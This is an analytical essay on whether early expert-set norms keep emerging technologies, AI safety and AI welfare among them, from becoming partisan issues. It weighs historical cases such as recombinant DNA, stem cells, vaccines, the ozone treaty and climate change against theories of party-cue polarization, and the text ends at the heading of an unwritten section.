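# Does setting norms early keep an emerging technology from becoming a partisan issue?

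## The question and how it can be tested

Political parties rarely have a position on a technology when it first appears, so for a while scientists, companies and officials can write rules for it that are not associated with either party. Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, want to settle the rules for AI before Democrats and Republicans divide over them. Some people make the same argument about AI welfare, which covers any interests AI systems may have of their own and what humans would owe them as a result.

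The window hypothesis holds that norms people agree on before parties take sides on a technology will last and will make later partisan division less likely. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this hypothesis to AI. It argues that an issue is more likely to stay nonpartisan if experts work out standards before it enters politics. Its examples include nuclear safety rules, which expert communities wrote, and the protection of the ozone layer, where industry helped design the solution. The author is tentative and disclaims any expertise on the subject.

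### Two kinds of biology, two histories

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1976, after biologists had called for caution, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, issued safety guidelines for working with it. The guidelines have stayed in place through every change of party in the White House since. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits them with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research, and proposes a successor that would cover all biohazards while easing the rules for low-risk work. NIH took comments on the draft until October 19, 2026, and the existing guidelines stay in place until it finalizes the new policy, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

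Embryonic stem cell research, by contrast, divided the parties. Researchers take these cells from human embryos a few days old and can turn them into any tissue of the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for the work, and in 2006 he vetoed a bill that would have expanded it. Gallup's *America* (2012) reported that 72% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans found such research morally acceptable. The division has lasted. In May 2026, Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* listed stem cell research among issues on which the parties were 24 to 38 points apart.

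The contrast between recombinant DNA and stem cells has at least two possible explanations, and choosing between them takes evidence from more than two cases. According to the window hypothesis, the DNA researchers wrote their rules before politicians got involved, and the stem cell researchers were too late. The other explanation is that research on embryos raised the question of abortion, on which the parties had already divided (Gallup found them 55 points apart in 2026). Splicing genes into bacteria raised no such question, so recombinant DNA might have stayed out of party politics even without guidelines.

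### Three claims in one

The window hypothesis is hard to test partly because it contains three separate claims, and the same history can support one and refute another.

- **An early norm lowers the later party gap.** This is a claim about opinion. Democrats and Republicans should end up closer together on the technology than they would have without the norm.
- **The norm survives even if the issue becomes partisan.** Here the claim is about the rule, and opinion could split badly without refuting it. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* gives an example of how a rule can hold its ground inside a partisan issue: gun control divides the parties deeply, yet majorities in both want to stop people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying guns.
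- **The norm itself does not become a partisan marker.** A partisan marker is a position that people read as a sign of which party someone belongs to. A rule can stay on the books and still turn into one.

School vaccination rules show why that last claim needs its own test. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been part of routine childhood immunization in the United States since the 1970s. In the mid-2010s, Pew Research Center found that 87% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans thought childhood vaccines were generally safe. Its *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) reports that 79% of Republicans in 2019 thought public schools should require the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for healthy children. That share fell to 57% by 2023 and 52% by October 2025, while Democratic support held steady.

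Support among Republicans has fallen far less for the vaccine than for the school requirement. In the 2025 survey, 78% of them still said the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks, 26 points more than supported the requirement. Every state still required the vaccine for public school at that point, though Florida was planning to end its school requirements. Republican support for the requirement fell despite decades of agreement. The decline came after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which suggests but does not prove that the dispute over new vaccines spread to this older rule.

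### What the terms mean

An early norm is a rule, standard or shared expectation about a technology that people adopt before the parties hold distinct positions on it. Laws, funders' guidelines and voluntary codes can all be early norms. Whether a norm is early depends on the parties' positions rather than the technology's age, so a rule adopted in a technology's third year can already be too late. Bush's restriction on funding for embryonic stem cell research, announced on August 9, 2001, hardly counts as an early norm, because Democrats and Republicans already differed. In a poll that began six days before the announcement, which appears in Gallup's *America* (2001), 53% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans wanted the government to fund research on embryos created for the purpose.

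The party gap is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to the same question. Here is an invented example:

*70% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favor licensing a new drug, so the party gap is 25 points.*
*A year later the figures are 50% and 25%: support has collapsed, and the gap is still 25 points.*

Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* (2015) reports that 71% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans, counting independents who lean toward each party, said that human activity was warming the Earth, a gap of 44 points.

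Measuring a trend in the party gap requires asking the same question each time, because answers vary with the details of the question. Gallup's *Stem Cell Research* records that, in a single poll in early August 2001, 55% of adults would fund research on discarded embryos, 46% on embryos created for research and 28% on embryos made by cloning. Comparing the 16-point party gap on funding in 2001 with the 28-point gap on moral acceptability in 2012 therefore wouldn't show a trend. Gallup did repeat the moral question, and the gap barely changed, from 25 points in 2005 to 28 in 2012. Gallup's 2012 poll of 1,024 adults had a margin of error of 4 points for the whole sample and a wider margin for each party's supporters, so a three-point gap can't be distinguished from no gap.

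Partisan polarization means that supporters or officials of opposing parties hold clearly different positions on an issue. Several things can make it more or less likely. A party cue is a signal from politicians or fellow partisans about which position one's own party holds, such as a senator's speech or a neighbor's yard sign. Salience is how much attention the public and politicians pay to an issue. It can be modest even during a fight in Congress. In 2005, for example, Gallup found that Americans were paying only an average amount of attention to the stem cell debate. Issue ownership is the public's habit of seeing one party as the one that cares about a problem or handles it better. Americans have long linked the environment with Democrats and national defense with Republicans, so a new technology that people associate with either issue may also become associated with that party.

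Lock-in is the process by which an early choice becomes hard to reverse. It affects rules more than opinion. Under the recombinant DNA guidelines, research institutions set up biosafety committees to review experiments, and laboratories report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days. Institutions developed staff, forms and habits around those duties. When NIH drafted its replacement policy in 2026, it proposed to strengthen the committees. That is roughly what we would expect from lock-in, but NIH may also have proposed it simply because the committees work.

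### Who is divided, and along what line

Voters and officials can divide at different times and to different degrees. In 2005, 47% of Republican voters called embryonic stem cell research morally acceptable and 47% called it morally wrong. Among Republicans, 36% wanted the funding restrictions eased or lifted, while 38% of Democrats wanted to keep or tighten them. The Republican president still vetoed the funding bill the next year. According to Gallup's *Stem Cell Veto Contrary to Public Opinion*, 61% of Americans considered the research morally acceptable, although only 11% wanted government funding with no limits.

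The distinction between officials and voters matters for the window hypothesis because officials write and repeal rules, while most of the available data describe voters. A narrow party gap in the polls offers little protection to a norm if one party's legislators have decided to attack it. Legislators can also keep up an arrangement that their own voters have begun to dislike. Where they exist, votes in Congress and the state legislatures are a better measure of how officials divide.

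People can fight bitterly over a technology, through boycotts, lawsuits and labeling campaigns, without dividing along party lines. In 2016, Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* found that 39% of American adults thought genetically modified food was worse for health than other food, while 48% saw no difference. Republicans (39%) and Democrats (40%) were about equally likely to think it was worse. Opinion varied far more with how much people cared about the subject, as 75% of those who cared deeply thought the food was worse for health, against 17% of those with little or no concern. If this counts as a success for early norms, it is a success only in limiting partisan division, which is all the window hypothesis predicts.

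### Five questions for every case

To compare one technology with another, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. **What did the norm say?** A rule that forbids something profitable is a harder test than a promise to hold meetings. Weak norms may survive because nobody gains much from breaking them.
2. **Who agreed to it, and when?** Agreement among scientists differs from agreement among legislators of both parties, and the date settles whether any window was open.
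3. **Did the parties already differ?** If they did, the norm was not early, and its later failure says nothing against the hypothesis. Differences on a neighboring issue, such as abortion in the case of embryos, also belong in the answer.
4. **Is the rule still in force?** Repeal, quiet neglect and replacement by something stricter are different fates. If NIH finalizes its draft, the 1976 guidelines will formally end, but it would be odd to describe an expansion of their scope as a defeat.
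5. **What did the party gap do afterwards?** The best evidence is one question that a pollster has repeated for years, along with a record of how officials voted.

The answers sort each case into one of four outcomes.

| | Issue stays non-partisan | Issue becomes partisan |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm kept** | The outcome that the window hypothesis predicts, though an easy issue could produce it too | The norm did not prevent division, but it survived division |
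| **Norm lost** | Something other than party conflict ended the norm, such as cost or new evidence | The norm neither prevented division nor survived it |

The grid doesn't show whether the rule itself has become a partisan marker, so one also has to check whether the parties differ over the technology or the rule. As of late 2025, the school vaccine requirement belonged under "norm kept" and "issue becomes partisan", and the requirement itself had become one of the things that divided the parties.

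### How far the cases can be trusted

The five histories are recombinant DNA, embryo research, genetically modified crops, nuclear power and social media moderation. With four possible outcomes, that is little more than one case per outcome. The cases also differ in almost everything besides the timing of their norms, including the money at stake, the religious objections and the decade. The decade may matter most. According to Pew's 2015 analysis, the public's views had become more consistently liberal or conservative over the previous two decades, and more closely aligned with party. A norm set in 1976 developed in a less partisan climate than one set in 2026 will, which may partly explain why it lasted.

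Selection is a second difficulty. People remember these five technologies because each led to a celebrated agreement or a public fight. The sample therefore leaves out norms that lapsed unnoticed and technologies that never needed a norm. Polling adds another bias, because pollsters ask about what people already argue over. Gallup's annual list of 20 moral questions includes embryonic stem cells and animal cloning but not recombinant DNA, which people argue about less, so recombinant DNA has the thinnest record of party opinion. Research on legislatures has a similar problem. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes temporary windows for bipartisan action on AI in the American states. It examines only bills that became law, and acknowledges that it could not observe bills that partisan conflict may have stopped.

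The question is hard to test because nobody can observe how the 1970s would have gone without the NIH guidelines, and whether Democrats and Republicans would have divided over gene splicing. A country with a different rule offers only a rough comparison, because its parties, churches and courts also differ. Experiments can randomly assign party cues to individuals and measure the effect on their opinions, but they cannot randomly assign a norm to a country and track the results for thirty years.

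The hardest problem is that early agreement may form mostly on easy issues. In 2012, for example, 10% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats found human cloning morally acceptable, and Gallup's 2026 poll again showed low acceptance in every party group. Legislators who banned cloning early would probably see the ban last and the parties stay together, and they might well credit their decision to act early. But the shared revulsion would have come before the ban, and would explain both the ban and the lack of partisan conflict afterward. A lasting norm is better evidence that acting early works if the parties had some reason to split over it, such as money, religion or the proper size of government.

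## The case for setting norms early

The case for acting early rests on the fear that one party could come to oppose AI safety measures altogether. According to the forum essay on politicization, there would then be little hope in the long run of averting the dangers of advanced AI. The essay calls keeping the subject out of party politics "an urgent priority."

The essay borrows its account of how issues become political from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. For years a few agencies, committees and interest groups may handle an issue in technical terms and change policy in small steps. Then a disaster, a new moral story in the media or a social movement pushes the issue into open party politics, where policy changes in jumps. The essay's example is gun control, which officials and experts once treated mainly as crime prevention. At a 1977 convention in Cincinnati,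 the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Gun control became a question of party and identity, and some states greatly tightened their gun laws while others greatly loosened them.

To keep AI safety in the technical phase, the essay suggests a confidential database, modeled on one in aviation, where AI companies would report incidents. It also suggests forums where experts and citizens could work through the issue before the parties take it up. Besides the ozone layer and nuclear safety, the essay's precedents include nuclear arms control and the technical rules of aviation and civil engineering.

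The philosopher Bradford Saad has made a similar argument about digital minds, meaning AI systems that can fare well or badly. Saad wrote in 2024 that their treatment was not yet a highly politicized topic, and that promoting their well-being may be more tractable "before the issue becomes politicized." Saad also gives reasons to act early that are unrelated to politicization. Governments and companies have made few decisions about digital minds, and the first ones may last. As the economy comes to depend on AI systems, people will also have more to lose by treating them well.

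Both arguments assume that something will keep an agreement in place once the technology becomes contentious. Several things could do this, but each works only under certain conditions.

### People who gain from the rule

Policy feedback is the process by which a policy changes the politics around it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), by the political scientist Paul Pierson, describes two ways this happens. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they supply information and cues that shape how people see politics. A safety law might work in the first way. It would create an agency that hires inspectors, companies would hire compliance staff, and other firms would start selling audits. All these people would then have a reason to oppose repeal.

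Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, is a famous example of a policy that built its own political support. President Lyndon Johnson expected seniors to mobilize to protect their new benefits, and the program has had steady support in Congress ever since. But Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), describe this kind of policy feedback as "contingent, conditional, and contested." One of their counterexamples is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which aimed to make the tax code simpler and more neutral. George H. W. Bush was vice president when it passed, yet as president he pushed for new corporate loopholes.

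A simpler tax code helps nearly everyone a little, so few people have a strong reason to fight for it. Most safety rules have the same problem, because their main benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. For a rule to build its own support, some group has to gain visibly from it and be able to organize. For a safety rule, that group is probably the people it employs and the companies that already comply and don't want to be undercut. An AI welfare rule would depend entirely on human defenders, because its intended beneficiaries couldn't vote or lobby.

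### The rising cost of reversal

The idea behind lock-in is that each step down a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds fifty balls of each color, drawing a red one raises the chance only to 50.5%.

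The urn shows why a modest push in the first years might achieve more than a large one later. It also shows that nobody can predict where the mix will settle. The people who push early may not get the result they wanted, and an inferior option can be locked in as firmly as a good one.

Pierson borrows four conditions for lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technologies: an arrangement is expensive to set up, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people plan on the assumption that it will win. A rule that laboratories must report accidents could meet all four. Laboratories would pay for a reporting system and train staff to use it, insurers would rely on the same forms, and everyone would budget on the assumption that the rule would continue. A signed pledge meets few of these conditions, and would be about as easy to drop in its tenth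 year as in its first.

Pierson argues that politics should be especially prone to lock-in. The downsides of switching come before the next election and the benefits after it, and lawmakers often make rules hard to undo because they expect their opponents to hold power one day. But Patashnik and Zelizer point out that opponents can defeat a rule without repealing it, by cutting its funding or passing new policies that leave it with no practical effect.

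### Newcomers who learn it as normal

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of an international norm into three stages. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt it. After a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm, others follow quickly because they want to belong and be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Professional training helps bring this about by teaching newcomers what to value as well as what to do.

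Advocates of early norms hope to reach that last stage. Reaching it through a profession requires training that most newcomers complete and some way to keep out people who reject the norm. Medicine has both, but nobody needs a license to train an AI model.

Women's suffrage, the main example in Finnemore and Sikkink, also fits the window hypothesis badly. By 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 called for it, twenty countries had given women the vote. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. In the first stage, suffragists went on hunger strike, broke windows and refused to pay taxes. Few people now question women's right to vote, but it became uncontroversial after a long public fight, and no early agreement protected it.

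### Politicians on the record

A politician who has voted for a rule looks inconsistent when attacking it, so passing a rule early with votes from both parties might discourage either party from attacking it later. This can only work while the same people hold office or their successors feel bound by the party's past positions.

Arms control, one of the forum essay's precedents, shows that the effect of setting norms early can wear off. During the 1950s and 1960s, a network of physicists and social scientists argued that defenses against nuclear missiles would make the arms race worse. They won over American officials and kept up links with Soviet scientists. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. After President Ronald Reagan announced a missile defense program in 1983, the idea became a Republican cause, and President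 George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The norm had lasted thirty years, but the nearly unanimous vote did not keep missile defense from becoming a partisan issue.

Statistical work on ordinary laws also fits this mechanism poorly. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a study by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that laws passed under unified government were more likely to survive in their original form than laws passed under divided government. One might have expected the reverse, since divided government usually forces the parties to compromise. But amending a law is less serious than repealing it, and compromises may need more amendment.

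### Nothing for a party to claim

If people see a problem as technical, neither party gains much by taking a side. The forum essay therefore advises using plain language and shared measurements, and keeping some distance from causes already tied to one party. Starting early should help, because people have not yet sorted themselves into camps. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024) that when people are less sorted, there are more "surprising validators," people who agree with the other side on some point and help each group understand the other.

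A technical framing lasts only if nobody powerful wants to replace it. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay whose author also wants AI safety to stay bipartisan, uses climate change as a warning. Protecting the planet for future generations had nearly universal appeal, but carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries. Those industries spent heavily on presenting climate as a left-wing cause, and the remedies resembled things the left already wanted. The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that takes continuous work to maintain. On that view, an early agreement gives its supporters some time, but they have to keep defending it.

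### Choosing before the effects are known

David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can steer a technology easily only while they know little about its effects, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories, customers have formed habits, and change is slow and expensive. Advocates of early norms usually cite the first half of the dilemma, that a technology is easier to steer early on, to explain the drawback of waiting for proof.

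Setting rules early is risky because people know least about the technology then, and the mechanisms above would preserve a mistaken rule as well as a sound one. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. Saad also wants early evaluations of AI well-being to be open to correction, because acting on today's poor understanding of what gives a system welfare could lead to serious errors.

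An early norm therefore has to be hard to abolish but easy to revise. One way to attempt this is to fix a procedure, such as review by a committee, and leave the detailed requirements open. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set terms for recombinant DNA research also had to choose what to fix and what to leave open.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer is probably the advocates' best example. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of the main CFCs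 by half before the end of the century.

CFCs were nearly sixty years old by then, but the parties had not taken opposing positions on them, so the treaty counts as an early norm. Reagan supported it although some of his officials resisted, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988. Governments soon strengthened it into a full phaseout. In 1995 some House Republicans introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phaseout, but they failed.

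Skeptics reply that the treaty lasted because it was cheap. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell replacements to the same customers. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that substitutes were possible within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Within weeks of the Senate vote, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States tens of billions of dollars through 2075 and bring trillions in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

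Climate policy also began with agreement. President George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it that year without a roll-call vote. No cheap replacement for fossil fuels existed at the time, and the parties later became deeply divided. The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is imperfect, because the climate convention set no binding cuts and so settled much less.

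The protocol's later history supports the same conclusion. A 2016 amendment extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor and all 27 opponents Republican. The treaty had worked for three decades by then, but that record didn't unite the party behind a measure that concerned the climate.

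Advocates can fairly answer that most of the substitutes weren't on sale in 1987, and that companies developed them because they expected the rules. To that extent, timing and cost worked together. Cost still looks like the better explanation of why the parties never divided over CFCs, because they did divide over climate, where the remedies were expensive, despite an early agreement.

### What the view predicts

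If early norms keep technologies from becoming partisan issues, then among technologies the parties had similar reasons to fight over, those where the norm came first should show smaller party gaps. An early, demanding norm followed by a deep partisan split would count against this view. So would a technology that stayed out of party politics without a norm, since that would suggest the norm wasn't needed elsewhere either.

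The mechanisms also imply that rules with staff, budgets and a place in professional training should outlast pledges that have none of these. Rules adopted after the parties divided should not last as long as earlier rules with similar content. If they do, adopting a rule early does not help it survive.

The best evidence should come from attempts to repeal an early norm. If setting norms early keeps a technology from becoming a partisan issue, the people who work under the norm should defend it, and so should politicians from both parties, including the party whose members are attacking it. A norm that survives only because a court blocks the repeal, or because nobody cares enough to finish it, is weak evidence for this view.

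## The case that party competition decides the outcome

A rival account holds that an issue becomes partisan when politicians or activists gain from dividing people over it, and that earlier agreement among experts, or even among legislators of both parties, does little to stop them. Missile defense fits this account well, since it became a Republican cause even though the Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty almost unanimously.

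### Voters follow leaders they trust

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people don't work out their own position on each political issue because there are too many. They adopt the positions of political figures they trust, mostly leaders of their own party. This is the core of party cue theory. It implies that partisan division should be deepest among people who follow politics closely, because they hear the most cues. A teaching handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, adds that people resist a message that clashes with their outlook only if they know enough to notice the clash.

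Some of Zaller's best evidence comes from the Vietnam War. In 1964 the Senate authorized military force by 88 votes to 2. Over the next two years, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while the best-informed liberals turned against it. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, attributes the difference to what each group had heard, since the pro-war message was stronger and only people who followed politics closely had picked up the new antiwar message. If liberals had been reasoning about the war for themselves, the two groups would probably have moved in the same direction.

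In the 2012 essay, Zaller also withdraws the leading role his theory gave experts. The 1992 book included a parable in which science-minded experts supplied the parties with new policies. Zaller now thinks that interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians matter more. Abortion is the main example. In the 1950s some hospital doctors complained that abortions often had nothing to do with the mother's physical health, and new laws followed. Feminists later won a place in the Democratic Party and religious conservatives in the Republican Party, and each group pushed its party to nominate candidates who shared its view.

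Voters' opinions on abortion then became more closely aligned with their party. Zaller cites a study by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels that followed the same people from 1982 to 1997. The correlation between their party and their opinion on abortion rose from 0.07 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the best-informed, it rose from 0.04 to 0.36. Some of these people changed parties to match their opinion, so voters don't follow party cues on every issue. But the doctors who first raised the issue had no control over how it developed politically, and scientists who write the first rules for a technology may not have any either.

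### How an issue changes sides

In issue evolution, an issue moves out of specialist policy debate and becomes one of the issues that define the parties. *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) divides this process into four steps. First, politicians change their positions, and then voters notice that the parties differ. Voters who care about the issue start to like one party more and the other less, and finally the parties' supporters hold different views.

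Their case is racial desegregation. They scored every member of Congress on votes about race from 1945 to 1980, and found that Republicans began as the more liberal party on the issue and ended as the more conservative one. The Senate began to shift in 1959, after liberal Democrats had replaced many liberal Republicans from the North. Voters hadn't caught up by 1960. In a survey that year, about 23% named the Democrats as the party more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 21% named the Republicans, and 56% saw no difference. The parties' supporters moved apart sharply in the mid-1960s, and Senate voting changed about four years before voters did.

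The gap among voters kept growing in the 1970s, when race was less prominent in politics. Once people had learned where each party stood, the division could last without a fight in the news.

The timing supports the idea that politicians moved first, but it doesn't show that they acted alone. Zaller notes that civil rights and labor leaders had worked for years to gain a foothold in the Democratic Party. Carmines and Stimson also stress that politicians send out far more cues than voters pick up, so nobody can tell beforehand which issue will catch on. Which party takes which side may also be partly accidental. In one online experiment, different parties took up the same new issues in different groups of participants.

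### Learning the party line

During a campaign, voters' opinions on a prominent issue often come to match their choice of candidate more closely. One explanation is priming, in which attention to an issue leads people to give it more weight when they judge politicians. In *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, Lenz (2009) tested this by reanalyzing four cases using repeated interviews with the same people, and found little sign of priming. Coverage of the issue taught some people where the parties or candidates stood, and many of them then adopted their own side's position.

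This finding weakens one of the main reasons for optimism that a new technology will stay nonpartisan, which is that Democrats and Republicans agree about it in polls. They may agree only because they haven't yet learned what their parties think. One test of this is the 2004 presidential campaign, in which the candidates disagreed about stem cell research.

New Zealand provides an unusually clean example because a survey asked about changing the national flag in 2013, before the government proposed a referendum on it, and again in 2016. The Association for Psychological Science's *Voters' Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions* reports that 30.5% of National Party voters and 27.5% of Labour voters had moved closer to their leader's position. Most voters in both parties didn't move that way, although some of them must have agreed with their leader from the start.

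Danish voters followed their parties more selectively. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) surveyed them before and during a referendum campaign on joining a new European institution. Those who learned their party's position adopted it if they were ambivalent about Europe or if it fit their general attitude, and resisted it if it conflicted. Few people have a settled attitude to an emerging technology, so party cues should be especially powerful there.

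Zaller points to Lenz's later finding that people who adopt their party's position on an issue give that issue little weight when they vote. A gap between the parties in polls may therefore overstate the pressure politicians feel to repeal a norm.

### Politicians bring their own causes

Party cue theory explains how voters take sides, but not why politicians take up an issue in the first place. In *Seductive Salience*, an essay on the politics of AI, Anton Leicht says that politicians who see an issue becoming big look for a way to link it to "the overall thrust" of their work. Senator Bernie Sanders has spent his career fighting corporate power and now wants a pause in AI development. Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, now criticizes AI labs too. Leicht thinks the left wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI even if nobody in the AI safety movement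 had spoken to it.

AI works through complicated systems, so people can easily blame it for things it didn't cause. Once job losses from AI become a prominent worry, Leicht expects people to blame AI for unemployment, whatever its cause. Support for regulation would then depend on how well politicians can tie AI to a wider grievance and how strongly voters feel about that grievance. A rule that experts designed to prevent accidents would have to survive a political fight about wages or corporate power, in which its technical merits would matter little.

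Leicht supports this with examples rather than a systematic test, and politicians who already care about corporate power may also have sincere worries about AI. Leicht still sees a use for early rules, and wants experts and companies to settle the ones that need precision while the public is paying little attention. On this view, an early agreement gives people time to write better policy but can't keep AI out of politics for good.

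### A model of partisans who dislike each other

Division can also spread among voters without any politician planning it. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) presents a mathematical model of people who copy their own party and avoid whatever the other party does.

Everyone in the model belongs to one of two parties, Red or Blue, and either supports or opposes something, such as a safety rule. At each step, one random person looks at their contacts and may change sides. Three numbers between 0 and 1 govern the choice. *L* is the pull of one's own party (the authors call it in-group love), *H* is the push away from the other party (out-group hate), and *d* is inertia. The person calculates a score:

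*score = L × (own-party supporters − own-party opponents) − H × (other-party supporters − other-party opponents)*

Each of the four groups is measured as a share of the person's contacts. The person supports the rule if the score is above *d*, opposes it if the score is below −*d*, and keeps their current position if the score is in between.

The main theorem assumes that there is no inertia, that everyone can see everyone else, and that support starts at the same level in both parties, but not at exactly half. The outcome then depends on *L*, *H* and *M*, the size of the larger party divided by the size of the smaller.

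| Outcome | Condition | Where people end up |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | *L/H* is greater than *M* | Both parties adopt the choice that was more popular at the start |
| Partisan polarization | *M* is greater than both *L/H* and *H/L* | The larger party adopts the choice that was more popular at the start, and the smaller party adopts the other |
| Non-partisan polarization | *H/L* is greater than *M* | Each party splits in half |

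The last outcome is unstable. If a few people in one party change their minds, the population slides into partisan polarization.

Suppose that 80% of each party supports a safety rule, and that Reds are 55% of the population and Blues 45%. Blue supporters are then 36% of the population and Blue opponents 9%, a difference of 27 points. Red supporters are 44% and Red opponents 11%, a difference of 33. If *L* is 0.8 and *H* is 0.6, a Blue voter's score is 0.8 × 27 − 0.6 × 33 = 1.8, so Blues support the rule and everyone ends up agreeing. If hostility is slightly higher, with *H* at 0.7, the score is −1.5. Blues then turn against the rule one after another while Reds come to support it, until the parties are completely split.

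In the model, parties that start with different levels of support can still reach consensus, but only if those levels are fairly close and *L/H* is greater than *M*. Early agreement can therefore help in a society with little partisan hostility, though even perfect agreement at the start isn't enough in a more hostile one.

The researchers also ran the model on real friendship networks from Facebook and Brightkite, another social network, and got similar results. But they assigned the party labels themselves and simulated every choice, so the test shows that the mathematics works on realistic networks without showing that people behave this way.

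The paper acknowledges that its main results keep *L* and *H* fixed, that it includes only two parties, and that people in the model copy or avoid others without considering the consequences of a choice. It leaves estimating *L* and *H* from data to future research. The model also has no politicians, activists or laws, and it leaves out salience by assuming that everyone always notices what the other party supports. This assumption matters a great deal here. The paper cites research finding that out-group hate overtook in-group love in the United States in 2012. With hate stronger than love, the model would rule out consensus on anything in an evenly mixed population, yet Democrats and Republicans still agree in rejecting human cloning.

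### Climate change

Climate change is a good test because agreement came before the partisan divide. According to Big Think, conservatives in the late twentieth century accepted the scientific consensus about as readily as liberals did. In 2015, Pew reported a 44-point gap between the parties.

In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula examined what drove changes in climate skepticism. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into an annual measure of skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one from 2001 to 2014, and used automated methods to track possible causes over the same years. They also surveyed 3,000 Americans. Cues from Democratic leaders were the most consistent predictor of skepticism, including among Republicans, and came before the changes in opinion. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans were reacting against Democrats' support for climate science.

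This is close to what the *PNAS Nexus* model would predict. Recruiting prominent champions to protect a norm can make one party's voters suspicious of it if most of the champions come from the other party. The timing is still only suggestive evidence of cause, since something else could have moved both Democratic leaders and Republican voters.

In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no effect on their doubts about evolution. Tesler's comparisons across periods and countries, along with an experiment, also showed that opinion on global warming responded strongly to cues from political leaders. Cues seem to matter most where people have no older belief, such as a religious one, to guide them.

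Other evidence suggests that a single cue does little. In *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, Skytte (2025) found that party cues in everyday news reports barely changed most people's policy views. This may be compatible with the evidence on climate, because climate opinion moved over decades and small effects could have added up. But the result makes it harder to believe that one speech or headline can polarize a technology overnight.

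Climate change shows that shared concern doesn't prevent a later partisan split. It is weaker evidence against early norms, because the United Nations climate convention required little of either party. It also doesn't show whether party competition or cost caused the split, since industry opposition to expensive remedies gave politicians something to gain from it.

### Technologies that never became partisan

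Anyone who argues that party competition decides the outcome has to explain why most new technologies never divide the parties. Carmines and Stimson acknowledge that "most issues most of the time lie dormant." One explanation is that politicians gain little from a subject that few voters notice. Another is that neither party would gain by taking a side. In 2016, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to distrust genetically modified food, so a party that took a side would have risked angering many of its own supporters.

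These explanations can easily become circular. If an issue turns partisan, one can always say that a party stood to gain, and if it doesn't, that neither party did. Polls can't settle whether a party stood to gain, because politicians also act on how they expect voters to react later. President John F. Kennedy privately said in 1963 that the United States had no prayer of staying in Vietnam, but he believed that voters wouldn't reelect him if he gave it up to the Communists. According to Zaller, polls at the time didn't show such a deep commitment to Vietnam.

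Researchers can test this account if they identify a party's possible gain from an issue before the parties divide over it. Signs of a possible gain would include organized activists within the party who want it to take up the issue, an existing party cause that the issue fits, and little risk of splitting the party's own voters. If the account is right, officials will divide before voters do where these signs are present, with or without an early norm.

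When a technology with an early norm never becomes a partisan issue, its history is not clear evidence for either side. The norm may have prevented an accident that would have put the technology in the news, or politicians may never have been interested in it. Even the Montreal Protocol is ambiguous evidence, because cheap substitutes for CFCs left Republicans with little to gain from attacking it.

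## The case for staying quiet, or for accepting partisan support

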